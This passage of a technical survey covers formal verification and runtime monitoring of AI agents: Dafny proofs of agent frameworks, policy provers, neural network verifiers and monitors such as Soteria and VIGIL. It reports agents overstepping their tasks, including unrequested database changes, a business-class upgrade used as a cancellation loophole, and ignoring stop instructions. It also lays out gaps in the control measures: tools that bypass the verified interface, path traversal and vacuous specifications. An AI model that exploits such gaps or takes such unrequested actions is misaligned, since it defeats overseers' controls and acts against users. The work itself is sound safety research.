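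The study itself provides a stronger defense. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected on a mailing list for safety engineers that a quoted summary of the study could mislead because it left out an important result. Fonseca and colleagues had specifically searched for bugs in how the three systems implemented their protocols, the hardest part to get right, and had found none. They found 12 protocol bugs in a year of reports for four widely used unverified systems, with at least one in each. They attribute the difference to redundancy, since verified code can violate its specification only if the code has a bug and a matching error in the specification or verifier hides it.

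Fonseca and colleagues caution against comparing total numbers of bugs, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. But only 12 of the 555 bugs in the sample, about 2%, were protocol bugs, so even a perfect proof of the protocol would have prevented only a small share of the problems that users reported. Management tools and storage on individual machines accounted for 390 bugs, or 70%, and none of the three verified systems had comparable features.

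A formal specification gives much less protection when nobody proves that the code follows it. Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, has a published formal specification, but Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* reports bugs in programs based on it. Antithesis sells testing tools and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Fonseca and colleagues also recommend testing alongside proof. Their tests, which target the boundaries of verified systems, detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

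### Which software gets verified

These cases don't show how often verification projects succeed, because teams that abandon a proof seldom publish anything about it. The successes also have a lot in common. Chakarov and colleagues list verified operating system kernels, compilers, cryptographic libraries and network protocols, including cryptographic code now in Firefox and the Linux kernel. They note that most of this software implements a published standard, so its developers had careful documentation and clear properties to prove.

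Narrow interfaces also make verification easier. Amazon's engine is a single function with two inputs and three possible answers. The policies that Zelkova analyzes contain no loops and no arithmetic beyond comparing numbers, and Cedar's designers left out features that would have made policy analysis undecidable.

A program that checks the approval rule could have a similarly narrow interface, taking a log and a proposed action and returning "allow" or "refuse". But Amazon's engineers could test their specification against 10¹⁵ decisions by an engine whose behavior they had agreed to treat as correct. To test the approval rule this way, a team would need a large record of actions that people had already labeled as reversible or irreversible, and of messages they had already labeled as approvals or not.

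## Proofs about AI systems: agent software and neural networks

An AI agent consists of a language model and ordinary software that turns the model's choices into file reads, tool calls and network requests. Dafny can verify the ordinary software, as it did for Amazon's authorization engine, but nobody has a specification of what the model will choose. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) avoids needing one by making "for all" range over every action the model could choose.

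### A model that may choose anything

They verified PocketFlow, a framework for building agents in about 100 lines of code. An agent in PocketFlow is a graph of nodes. Each node does one piece of work and then returns an action label, and a central loop follows the edge with that label to the next node. Larger frameworks such as LangChain contain a similar loop.

In the Dafny version, the language model is an external method with no body. Without its parameters, it looks like this:

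```dafny
method {:extern} GetAction() returns (action: Action)
```

Action is a data type with four kinds of action. The method has no "ensures" line, so Dafny can use only the type of the result and must prove the code after the call correct for every value of that type. The proof holds whether the model is well trained or under an attacker's control.

The framework keeps lists of the files it has read and the tools it has called, and it counts its steps. Moon and Varshney prove that three properties hold in every state of every run:

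- ∀j ( 0 ≤ j < |reads| → StartsWith(reads[j], root) )
- ∀j ( 0 ≤ j < |calls| → calls[j] ∈ allowed )
- steps ≤ max

In words, every file read lies under one folder, every tool call is on an approved list, and the number of steps stays within a limit. The first formula may be weaker than this English version. If StartsWith compares text, as its name suggests, the path `/workspace/../home/keys` satisfies it for the folder `/workspace`, even though it leads out of that folder. Other code would have to resolve such paths before the check.

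The proof follows the pattern of IronFleet. Moon and Varshney describe the framework once as a simple abstract machine and once as a detailed machine that follows the actual loop. Dafny then proves three facts about them:

1. The two machines start in matching states.
2. From matching states, whenever the detailed machine responds to an action, the abstract machine can respond to the same action with a matching event, and the new states match again.
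3. If the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the detailed step.

Suppose the folder is `/workspace` and the model asks to read `/home/ana/keys`. The detailed machine refuses and produces an event with no effect. The abstract machine has a step with no effect for the same request, so the two states still match. Repeating this for each action turns any detailed run into an abstract run with the same sequence of actions. Dafny has separately proved that the abstract machine obeys the policy for every sequence, so by the third fact, the detailed machine does too.

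The second fact has a "there exists" inside a "for all", the combination that can keep a solver generating new terms forever. The Dafny proof avoids this by defining functions that compute the abstract state and event from the detailed ones. These act as Skolem functions, so the solver only has to check that the step they describe is legal.

Moon and Varshney used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to explore the code and Claude Opus 4.7 to write the specifications and proofs in Dafny. They ran the process twice on each of two workflows, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. In all four runs, Dafny verified every path through the workflow, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. Writing the proofs took far more computation than checking them, between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens per run.

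### Effects that bypass the interface

The theorem is about events in the verified framework. To apply it to the outside world, Moon and Varshney assume "effect exclusivity", which means the agent can affect that world only through the verified interface. This assumption would fail if the approved list included a tool that runs Python code, because the model could use it to open a network connection directly. The framework would record one approved tool call, and all three properties would still be true.

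The theorem also does not cover bugs in Python, the operating system or the hardware, so Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox, which limits what the whole process can do. But sandboxes seldom have proofs of their own, and they depend on the operating system. Copy Fail, a Linux flaw disclosed in April 2026, had let ordinary programs gain extra privileges for nearly a decade.

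The code that turns the model's text into an action is also part of the trusted base, though little of it has to be correct for the policy to hold. If it misparses a request for one file as a request for another, the framework still applies the folder rule to the second file, so the agent may act on the wrong file, but only one that the policy allows.

The proof also becomes less useful as individual actions become more powerful. If the interface has a separate action for deleting an object, a specification can require approval for that object first. If the agent deletes things through shell commands, the verifier has only a string, and someone has to define which strings have irreversible effects.

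*Tether* (2026), another agent policy engine with a machine-checked proof, instead runs actions in a sandbox and infers what they did from their processes, files and network calls.

### A rule about a list that stayed empty

Moon and Varshney gave the language models a template for the safety properties, with fields for file reads, tool calls and steps. In half of the runs, the model that wrote the properties received only the template and a description of the interface. In the other half, it also received the program. A model with access to the program may write a specification that merely describes what the program does, and the program would automatically satisfy that specification.

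The template suited the workflow that reads files but had no field for the documents read in the second workflow. In that workflow, the agent may read only documents on an approved list, and the program records them in a list called `docs_read`.

The model without access to the program used the closest available field, treating each document read as a tool call. The rule about approved tools therefore required every document the agent reads to be on the approved list. That rule is correct but misnamed, so anyone reviewing the specification has to know about the substitution.

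The model that could see the program recognized that documents are not tools. It wrote a specification in which no step ever adds anything to the list of tool calls. That list starts empty and stays empty, so |calls| is always 0, and the second property becomes

∀j ( 0 ≤ j < 0 → calls[j] ∈ allowed )

No number satisfies 0 ≤ j < 0, so the formula is vacuously true. It would remain true even if the workflow read every confidential document in the collection. The specification also left the list of file reads unchanged, so only the limit on steps still restricted anything.

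Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three automated checks that Moon and Varshney had set up to catch bad specifications. One check confirmed that the Dafny code was well formed. Another weakened the proof's invariant, and the third planted a mistake in the proof; both required verification to fail. Verification failed both times because the invariant contained real facts about the loop, such as the history's length matching the step counter. None of the checks tested whether each safety property had anything to apply to.

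Moon and Varshney propose an additional check that every such list can become non-empty. For tool calls, this means proving

∃s ( Reachable(s) ∧ |calls(s)| > 0 )

where s is a state of the program. One run with one approved tool call would be enough. The check would have caught this specification, but a workflow that both called a tool and read documents could pass it with the documents still unmonitored. One mismatched workflow also can't show how often language models write specifications like this.

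### Comparing permissions before and after a change

PocketFlow's limits stay the same throughout a run, but an agent that works for days may need permissions that nobody foresaw. NVIDIA's open agent runtime, OpenShell, controls agents' access from outside the sandbox. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes how a blocked agent can ask for more access. After OpenShell refuses a network request, the agent proposes a rule, and a developer approves or rejects it. The approval covers the rule, and the agent's explanation is only context.

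A developer may read a rule and still miss what it permits, so OpenShell includes a prover that works out which requests the rule makes possible. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) introduces the approach and relates it to earlier proofs about AWS policies.

Suppose an agent may use curl, a program that sends web requests, to read anything from api.github.com. It now wants to upload some release metadata. It proposes a rule that also allows PUT requests, which write data, to the same host. If Old and New are the policies before and after the change, the solver looks, as in Zelkova's comparisons, for a request x that only the new policy allows:

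∃x ( New(x) ∧ ¬Old(x) )

The two policies agree on the program, the host and the port, so only the method m matters:

(m = GET ∨ m = PUT) ∧ ¬(m = GET)

This is satisfiable with m = PUT. For a change of this kind, OpenShell reports that curl can now send PUT requests to api.github.com. Because the path is unrestricted, a PUT request to `/repos/acme/app/collaborators/eve` is also a witness. On GitHub, that request invites the user eve to the project. The agent asked only to upload metadata, but its rule would also allow the invitation, if the agent's credentials permit it.

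Most useful changes allow something new, so a finding doesn't by itself mean that the developer should refuse. OpenShell's *Maximum Policy Envelope Spike* describes a prototype that compares the proposal with a maximum policy that security staff approved in advance. If the maximum allows all GET requests but only PUT requests to paths that begin with `/repos/acme/app/contents/`, the agent's rule fails. A rule that adds only PUT requests to `/repos/acme/app/contents/release.json` passes, because the solver finds no request that the rule allows and the maximum forbids.

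The prototype represents a request by its program, host, port, network layer, method and path. OpenShell's notes list features that the prototype did not yet cover, including query parameters, rules that deny access, and MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools. The prototype returned "unsupported" for these features. This is safer than ignoring them, because a solver that ignored a denial rule could wrongly conclude that a property holds or that it fails.

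Because x ranges over single requests, the prover can't express the approval rule, which depends on what came earlier. It also can't detect harm from a series of individually allowed requests.

In August 2026, Google released a related tool, also based on Z3, for policies in its Common Expression Language. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) explains that tests are a poor safeguard when an agent writes the policy, because the agent may fit the policy to the existing tests and the policy may then fail in use.

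### Neural networks and nearby inputs

A proof about a neural network has to deal with the arithmetic inside the model. The most common property is local robustness: slight changes to an image must not change its label. For an image a and a largest permitted change ε, the property is

∀x ( distance(x, a) ≤ ε → label(x) = label(a) )

where the distance is the largest difference between corresponding pixels. The negation is

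∃x ( distance(x, a) ≤ ε ∧ label(x) ≠ label(a) )

The solver rewrites the formula without quantifiers. It drops the "there exists" and treats the pixels of x as unknowns. The distance condition becomes two inequalities per pixel, and the network becomes one equation per neuron. The last condition becomes an "or" over the other labels, at least one of which must score as high as the original.

A neural network's equations are almost linear. A typical neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), a function called a ReLU. Each ReLU creates two cases, one with z positive and one with z zero or negative.

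A toy network has one input x and one neuron h = max(0, x − 1). It gives label A the score 1 − h and label B the score 2h, so at x = 1, A wins by 1 to 0. To prove that A wins for every input within 0.25 of x = 1, the solver looks for an x between 0.75 and 1.25 with 2h ≥ 1 − h, which means h ≥ 1/3. In this range, h is 0 when x ≤ 1 and x − 1 when x > 1, so it is at most 0.25 and the answer is unsat. For a distance of 0.5, x = 1.4 is a counterexample, because h = 0.4 and B wins by 0.8 to 0.6.

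With 300 ReLUs, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that delays splitting into cases as long as possible. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, about ten times as many as earlier methods could handle. One property was that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. This property must hold for all situations in a whole region, not only for those near one example, as in local robustness.

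Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is hard because a network can encode any SAT problem, so a method that quickly verified every network would also quickly solve every SAT problem. In the encoding, 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The neuron max(0, q − p) then outputs 0 when "p or not q" is true and 1 when it is false. Other conditions of this kind work in the same way, so the sum of their neurons is 0 exactly when all the conditions hold. Inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, but requiring max(0, 2p − 1) = p for each input p limits them to 0 and 1.

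#### The verification competition

Newer tools usually compute ranges before splitting the problem into cases. In the toy network, x between 0.75 and 1.25 puts h between 0 and 0.25. A then scores at least 0.75 and B at most 0.5, which proves the property without splitting. In larger networks, the computed ranges tend to widen from layer to layer until the score ranges overlap. The tool then divides the problem, for example by fixing the sign of one neuron, and computes narrower ranges for each part.

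α,β-CROWN, a tool that does this on graphics processors, won the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, has a design closer to Reluplex and combines a SAT-style search with a theory solver for networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 13 tools from eleven teams and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems. A year earlier, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, eight teams had competed on 25 benchmarks.

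The competition's benchmarks still include the ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 parameters each. The largest network, the image classifier VGGNet16, has 138 million, roughly 10,000 times as many. Its benchmark contains only 18 problems, with six hours of computing time in total, and a tool may run out of time on any of them. Its inclusion therefore doesn't mean that tools can verify any given property of a network that size. The largest language models have at least a thousand times as many parameters as VGGNet16, while the competition's sentence classifier has about 4,000 and takes just 30 numbers as input.

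A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, but the organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance. They can reject a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but they can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, reports "unsat" when an extensive search finds no violations, which its developer acknowledges is not a proof. Researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Its high rank is good evidence that it rarely gives wrong answers on these problems, but doesn't prove that the verifier itself is correct.

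Rounding also causes difficulty. Many verification methods assume exact real numbers, but networks run on floating-point numbers, so a score near the boundary between two labels can fall on either side depending on the software. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples. As Ladner and colleagues explain, two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, one for the original problem and one for the relaxed version. In 2026, the organizers required counterexample inputs to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output satisfied the specification only to within 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the organizers did not use the result to penalize tools that claimed a proof.

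### Fairness and pairs of inputs

Some properties compare two inputs. Suppose a bank's network decides on loans from an applicant's income, debt and sex. One definition of fairness is that the decision never depends on sex:

∀x ∀y ( SameExceptSex(x, y) → decision(x) = decision(y) )

The negation describes two applicants who differ only in sex and receive different decisions. The solver needs two copies of the network in one formula, one for each applicant, which doubles the number of ReLUs and squares the number of possible cases. Until 2026, the competition's specification format could not express a property that uses the same network twice. Ladner and colleagues report that a new version can, and they list fairness among the properties that the fifth-place tool, NNV, covers.

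A proof of this formula covers every pair of applicants, including combinations of income and debt that no real person has. But a network that never receives the applicant's sex satisfies the formula automatically, even if it uses another fact, such as a job title, that largely reveals the applicant's sex. People who object to this need a different formula. If they want men and women to receive loans at the same rate, the property concerns proportions in a population, so the specification must describe that population.

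Requiring robustness for every pair of nearby inputs would be too strict. If a network labels one image "cat" and another "dog", the label must change somewhere between them, and two images on either side of that boundary can be arbitrarily close. Only a network that gives every image the same label could meet this requirement, so researchers prove robustness around particular inputs.

### Properties with no formula to check

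Local robustness does not require the original label to be correct. If a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a robustness proof shows that it makes the same mistake on every sufficiently similar image. The rule people want is

∀x ( StopSign(x) → label(x) = stop )

but nobody has a formula that defines StopSign in terms of pixels. Engineers train networks to recognize signs because they can't write such a definition.

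"The model never deceives" is even harder to define. It can be written as ∀x ¬Deceives(x), with x ranging over conversations, but deception depends on what is true, what the model represents as true, and what it leads the listener to believe. The network's equations have variables for numbers inside the model but don't define how those numbers relate to any of these. If Deceives is left uninterpreted, the solver can assign it any meaning and will immediately find a spurious counterexample. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and deception from their method because judging them requires interpreting the model's output.

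A developer could replace the predicate with a second network D that scores replies for deception:

∀x ( D(reply(x)) < 0.5 )

This formula is precise, and a solver might prove it for small enough networks and a limited set of inputs. The proof would establish only that no reply gets a high score from D. A deceptive reply that D fails to recognize would also satisfy the formula, and a better solver would not reveal the error. Verified agent software has a similar limit. It can stop an agent from emailing anyone outside an approved list, but it will let through a misleading email to anyone on the list.

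## Experiments with agents whose actions are checked against formal rules

The booking tools in *τ²-Bench* cancel any reservation an agent asks them to cancel, whether or not the airline's policy allows it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) notes that the policy document warns about this twice. In 54 of 100 runs in the paper's tests, an agent running on the language model Qwen3-235B made at least one database change that its task did not call for. Several research groups have tested agents whose requests to tools like these are first checked against formal rules, and measured how often the agents still break rules and how many tasks they complete.

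### Soteria's rules and plans

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, use the same formal rules twice. Dafny checks an agent's plan before the agent acts, and a monitor checks each tool call before it runs. In its simplest form, their rule about flown flights is

∀c ∃d ( d ≺ c ∧ d.reservation = c.reservation ∧ d.result = true )

Here c is any call that cancels a reservation, d is a call to a tool that confirms no flight has been flown, and ≺ means "comes before". The formula has the same structure as the approval rule, but requires a successful check instead of an approval. Other rules limit the values in a call, such as the number of gift cards in a booking, or require a value to come from an earlier tool result.

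A language model drafted the rules from the policy documents, and the researchers reviewed and completed them by hand. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24 rules for the airline, 33 for an online shop and 41 for Toolathlon, a collection of longer tasks with files, terminals and documents.

Before acting, the agent writes a plan in a small programming language. Each step makes at most one tool call, and conditions on the results determine the next step. One faulty plan looks up a reservation, calculates the hours since booking, and cancels if 24 or fewer have passed, without checking whether any of the flights have already been flown.

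To test a plan, Soteria translates it into Dafny and adds ghost variables that log the calls on each path. At every point where the plan can end, Dafny has to prove an assertion for each rule. With shortened names, the one for flown flights is:

```dafny
assert forall i :: 0 <= i < |cancels| ==>
  exists j :: 0 <= j < |checks| &&
    checks[j].step < cancels[i].step &&
    checks[j].reservation == cancels[i].reservation &&
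    checks[j].result;
```

On the path that cancels, `cancels` has one entry and `checks` is empty, so no j exists and the proof fails. The agent gets the error message and can revise the plan up to eight times. The agent has not called any tools yet, so nobody has lost a reservation because of the mistake.

The lookup's result isn't available to Dafny, so the proof has to cover every possible booking age. The proof relies on contracts that describe what each tool returns. Dafny also checks that the plan can't get stuck. For example, the conditions "24 hours or less" and "more than 24 hours" cover every possible age, so one of them always applies. Plans can't contain loops, so the agent doesn't have to find loop invariants.

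He and colleagues also give the agent a library of sub-plans, which are verified procedures for common jobs such as cancellations. A larger plan can call a sub-plan and rely on its contract, just as Dafny code relies on a method's contract. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, Dafny verified 65 of 68 plans when the agent had this library, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

The language model that carries out a plan may still depart from it. The monitor therefore adds each proposed call to the run's log and checks the resulting log against the rules. If the agent tries to cancel without checking for flown flights, the monitor blocks the call and reports which check is missing. The agent can then consult the plan to work out how to return to it.

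### Conformance and completed tasks

The experiment covered 207 tasks: 50 for the airline, 114 for the shop and 43 from Toolathlon. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each attempted every task once. The comparison systems were an agent with no guardrail; NeMo Guardrails, which uses a language model to judge every call; and AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts, two monitors that check formal rules without a plan.

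Conformance is the share of runs that break no formal rule. With Soteria, it was 100% for every model on every benchmark, and no other system exceeded 93%. Conformance alone is a poor measure, because an agent that does little breaks few rules. AgentSpec with GPT-5.4-mini reached 93% on Toolathlon but completed only one of the 43 tasks, and it broke a rule in that one.

He and colleagues therefore also report the success rate, the percentage of tasks completed without breaking any rule. Soteria's success rate was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than the best comparison system's, depending on the model and benchmark. Part of this lead comes from the definition of success, since tasks the other systems completed while breaking a rule don't count. The next table gives the percentage of tasks completed, whether or not a rule was broken, first for the best comparison system and then for Soteria.

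| Model | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0 / 60.0 | 28.1 / 35.1 | 11.6 / 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.0 / 62.0 | 42.1 / 45.6 | 16.3 / 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0 / 70.0 | 38.6 / 56.1 | 20.9 / 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.0 / 88.0 | 53.5 / 90.4 | 30.2 / 18.6 |

Soteria leads in seven of the twelve comparisons, ties in three and trails in two. The largest gain, for Opus 4.6 in the shop, came mostly from completing required changes rather than preventing violations. Without a plan, Opus often collected all the information it needed and then handed the customer to a human. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that required one. The plan specified which change to make and when.

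The main results come from a single attempt at each task. He and colleagues also ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing only three revisions per plan to save money. Soteria's average success rate was 50.8% and AgentSpec's was 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The difference in conformance was clearer, at 100% for Soteria and 91.2% for AgentSpec.

Planning is expensive in a conversation because the agent writes a new plan each time the customer replies. An airline task with Opus cost about $0.80 on average, compared with $0.32 without a guardrail. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and their average cost fell from $0.97 without a guardrail to $0.43 with one.

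### Separating the proofs from the monitor

On the 50 airline tasks, He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time, starting with an agent that writes a plan nobody checks.

| Configuration | Conformance, GPT-5.4-mini | Conformance, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked plan | 74% | 54% |
| With Dafny proofs | 80% | 56% |
| With sub-plans | 80% | 58% |
| With the monitor | 100% | 100% |

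Proving the plans raised the number of conforming tasks by three for one model and one for the other, differences small enough to be due to chance. The proofs have little effect because they cover only the plan, and the agent can still depart from it. The monitor raised Gemini's success rate, the share of tasks completed without breaking a rule, from 38% to 62%. Gemini completed 62% of the tasks with or without the monitor, so the whole gain came from avoiding rule violations.

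This test did not include a monitor without proofs, so it can't show how much the proofs add to a monitor. They might still help an agent finish its task after a blocked call. *The Verifier Tax* reports that blocking can otherwise leave an agent unable to continue. In its experiments with two smaller models on an earlier version of the airline and shop benchmarks, checks intercepted up to 94% of the actions that broke the policy, but the agents rarely went on to complete the task safely.

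### The same rules enforce and score

Soteria's full conformance follows almost entirely from its design, because the monitor refuses any call that would break a rule and the score counts violations of those same rules. The result is evidence that the monitor works, but an agent would also score 100% if the rules misstated the airline's policy.

He and colleagues did find errors of this kind. While auditing the results, they corrected rules they had encoded wrongly and added missing ones. These changes improved the rules, but the team made them after seeing the agents attempt these tasks. Rules written for a new policy would not have had that benefit.

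The published rules still differ from the policy in places. None of the 24 airline rules covers the requirement to get the customer's "yes" before changing the database, so an agent that cancels a flight without asking can have perfect conformance. The policy also sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a canceled flight and $50 for a delayed one. One rule accepts either amount and another requires the flight to be canceled or delayed, but neither links the amount to the flight's status, so paying $100 per passenger for a delay satisfies both.

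In one run without a guardrail, the agent upgraded a reservation to business class and then canceled it, because the policy allows cancellations in business class. He et al. call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, though the benchmark gave the run full credit. Their formal rule requires only that an earlier lookup showed a business-class cabin, so an agent could satisfy it by looking up the reservation again after the upgrade, if no flight had been flown.

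Soteria cannot check whether a customer has confirmed an action, because its log contains tool calls and not messages. *PolicyGuard* (2026) divides the airline policy into individual requirements and finds that, by one count, 60.5% of them depend on the conversation or an earlier lookup as well as the arguments of the current call. Soteria can handle the lookups but not the conversation. *PROBE* (2026), which trains models to audit agents in a similar booking system, checks 16 of its 20 policies with ordinary code. For the other four, including explicit confirmation, it used a language model as a judge during training.

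### Why a finished run is easier to check than a plan

Suppose the log of a run contains three events:

1. look up reservation R
2. check R for flown flights, with the result "none flown"
3. cancel R

In the flown-flight rule, c can only be event 3 and d can only be event 2. The rule therefore reduces to three quantifier-free facts that a program can check: 2 is less than 3, R equals R, and the check succeeded.

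*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses grounding to turn rules about the order of events into formulas without quantifiers, and it takes their truth values from the log. The log records every value used in these formulas, so the check always ends with a definite answer. This works for any first-order rule over the log whose basic conditions a program can evaluate, including rules that no solver could prove in advance.

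Rules can be checked without an SMT solver. Soteria's monitor evaluates its rules directly on the log, as MonPoly does. VIGIL uses the solver Z3, partly because it can return an unsatisfiable core, a small set of conditions that cannot all be true. This core identifies the event responsible for the violation.

A finite log also lets a program trace chains of influence, even though no first-order formula can define chains of every length. The program follows the recorded links until it finds no new events. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) writes rules in a language based on Datalog, a database language with recursive definitions, and applies them to a graph of which events led to which.

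A plan is harder to check because its tool calls haven't happened yet. Their results could be any number, text or list that the contracts allow, and the solver may need quantified formulas to cover them all. Soteria gives Dafny ten seconds to check each state of a plan. If Dafny can't prove a rule and the agent runs out of revisions, the agent proceeds with a partly verified plan and a warning about the unproved rules.

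*MANTRA* (2026) writes rules as conditions on every run of up to h steps, then uses Z3 to search for a run on which two formal versions of a procedure disagree. The search covers many runs at once, but it misses errors that first appear after step h.

### A duty that comes after the action

Two of Soteria's 98 rules require an agent to read a file back after writing or editing it. For writing, the rule is

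∀c ∃d ( c ≺ d ∧ d.path = c.path )

where c is a call that writes a file and d is a call that reads one. Immediately after any write, the formula is false, because no later read exists yet. But the agent has done nothing wrong, since it can still read the file. A monitor that blocked every call that made this formula false would forbid all writing.

If a rule requires an agent to read a file after writing it, a monitor that allows the write may be unable to enforce the read. The agent may stop first, and the monitor can only block calls, not force the agent to make one. Soteria and VIGIL therefore check such rules at the end of a run. A monitor can then report the missing read, but only after the unchecked file has been written.

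A deadline helps only a little. If the rule requires a read within the next five events, the monitor can report a failure after the fifth. It could also refuse every other call until the agent reads the file. Even then, the agent could stop without reading it.

A proof in advance can cover duties such as reading a file after writing it, because it examines whole paths through the plan. Dafny can verify that every path that writes a file later reads it. The proof applies to an actual run only if the agent follows the plan to the end. In one Toolathlon task, Gemini without a guardrail made only two calls, one to list some experiment results and one to write a file. It didn't look at the folder first or read the file afterwards. For the two read-back rules, Soteria's 100% on Toolathlon depended on the agents making the reads.

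### A solver that checks each tool call

In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) put Z3 between the agent and its tools. They translated the airline policy into SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, with help from a language model and manual corrections. When the agent proposes a call, GPT-4o reads the conversation and fills in the values of the policy's variables, such as the customer's membership level. Z3 then checks whether the call is consistent with the policy, permitting it if the result is "sat" and blocking it if the result is "unsat". After a blocked call, the agent gets up to three chances to revise its plan, with an unsatisfiable core as the explanation.

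This use of "sat" makes gaps in the policy dangerous. An early translation contained a rule like this one:

BookedWithin24Hours → CancelAllowed

If the customer booked three days ago, the 24-hour condition is false, so the rule holds whatever the value of CancelAllowed. Z3 can then set CancelAllowed to true and return "sat", which lets the cancellation through. People reading "you may cancel within 24 hours" understand that later cancellations need some other justification, but the formula doesn't include that requirement. Winston and colleagues found such gaps partly by running the benchmark and repairing rules that allowed bad calls.

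If Z3 instead had to prove that the policy makes CancelAllowed true, it would fail for the three-day-old booking, and the checker would block the call. But the checker would also block legitimate cancellations whose justification the translation had left out.

GPT-4.1, acting as the agent, attempted each of the 50 airline tasks four times. The checker reduced the share of the agent's database changes that were invalid from about half to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct changes. The overall success rate rose only slightly, but the agent became more consistent. When success required completing a task in all four attempts instead of one, the success rate fell by 26% with the checker and 40% without it.

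The remaining 29% is more informative than a perfect score would have been, because Winston and colleagues compared the agent's changes with those the benchmark expected, not only with their own formulas. A call can satisfy every formal rule and still change the wrong reservation. GPT-4o can also misread the conversation, and Z3 then correctly checks the wrong values.

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses proof to check the monitor. A language model writes a Python function that decides whether an action is allowed, along with the function's preconditions and postconditions. After automatically generated tests, the Python verifier Nagini must prove that the postconditions hold for every input that meets the preconditions. The function then checks actions while the agent runs. When it detects a violation, the system can end the task, block the action, withhold the tool's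 result or ask the agent for a new plan.

In one of Miculicich and colleagues' benchmarks, an agent answers questions about hospital databases, and each user's role determines which data they may see. A proof can establish that the function checking requests never approves a forbidden combination of role and database. But a language model extracts the function's inputs from the agent's data, and if it records the wrong role, the verified function can approve a request it should have denied. The proof also depends on conditions written by a language model. The system asks the user about ambiguities to catch misunderstandings in these conditions, or chooses default assumptions if no user is available.

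*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath et al., 2025) presents Agent-C, which also checks rules at run time, including rules about the order of calls and the flow of data between them. According to He and colleagues, Agent-C does not verify a plan in advance.

### Monitors judged against human labels

VIGIL enforces the written instructions that come with agent "skills", which are packages of tools and guidance. Claude Opus 4.6 translates the instructions into a small rule language, with forms such as "never A", "A only after B" and "after A, eventually B". Z3 then checks each rule against the log.

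One recorded run, from a task that processes video from a car's camera, contains a violation that can't be detected from any single call. The agent estimated the camera's motion and used the estimate to find moving objects. The instructions required validation before use, but the agent validated the final output and not the estimate. A rule that required only some validation could miss this. VIGIL's rule requires the agent to validate the same result that the later step uses.

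The main test used 152 recorded runs. People had labeled 72 of them as violations and 80 as acceptable, so errors in the formal rules could lower the score.

| System | Violations flagged, of 72 | Acceptable runs flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

Progent lists the calls an agent may make and rejects all others, which explains its many false alarms. Opus, used as a judge, read the whole log and raised the fewest false alarms, but missed a third of the violations. On AgentDojo, where a single suspicious call usually reveals an attack, VIGIL and the judge performed almost equally. VIGIL made 298 correct detections and raised 35 false alarms, while the judge made 297 and raised 34.

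VIGIL's mistakes came from the steps before the solver. In one missed violation, an agent's script created an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between, but the log recorded only that the script had run. In one false alarm, the language model dropped the word "bulk" from a restriction on bulk changes to a calendar, so VIGIL flagged an agent for rescheduling one appointment.

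Checking a run took 4.38 seconds on average. Translating the instructions accounted for 4.05 seconds of this, and the solver stage for 0.27. Li and colleagues suggest storing the translated rules for reuse, which would avoid most of the delay.

The researchers also tried VIGIL on 216 runs with published skills from companies such as Databricks, Cloudflare and NVIDIA. It raised 44 alerts, of which they confirmed 34. For example, Databricks' instructions tell the agent to stop if the company's command-line program is missing or out of date. One agent checked the version, didn't get the required answer, and carried on. The researchers had replaced the external programs with harmless substitutes, so these runs show what VIGIL would have blocked but not how a working agent would have responded.

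### False alarms on ordinary work

Kekatos and colleagues measured how often general safety rules interfere with legitimate tasks. Their five rules require prior approval for deleting things, disabling protections, moving money, sending data out and changing settings. The rules flagged the harmful final step in 71.8% of the STAC attacks and fired in 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks against GPT-4o. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%). Kekatos and colleagues consider this rate too high for automatic blocking but acceptable for selecting runs for human review.

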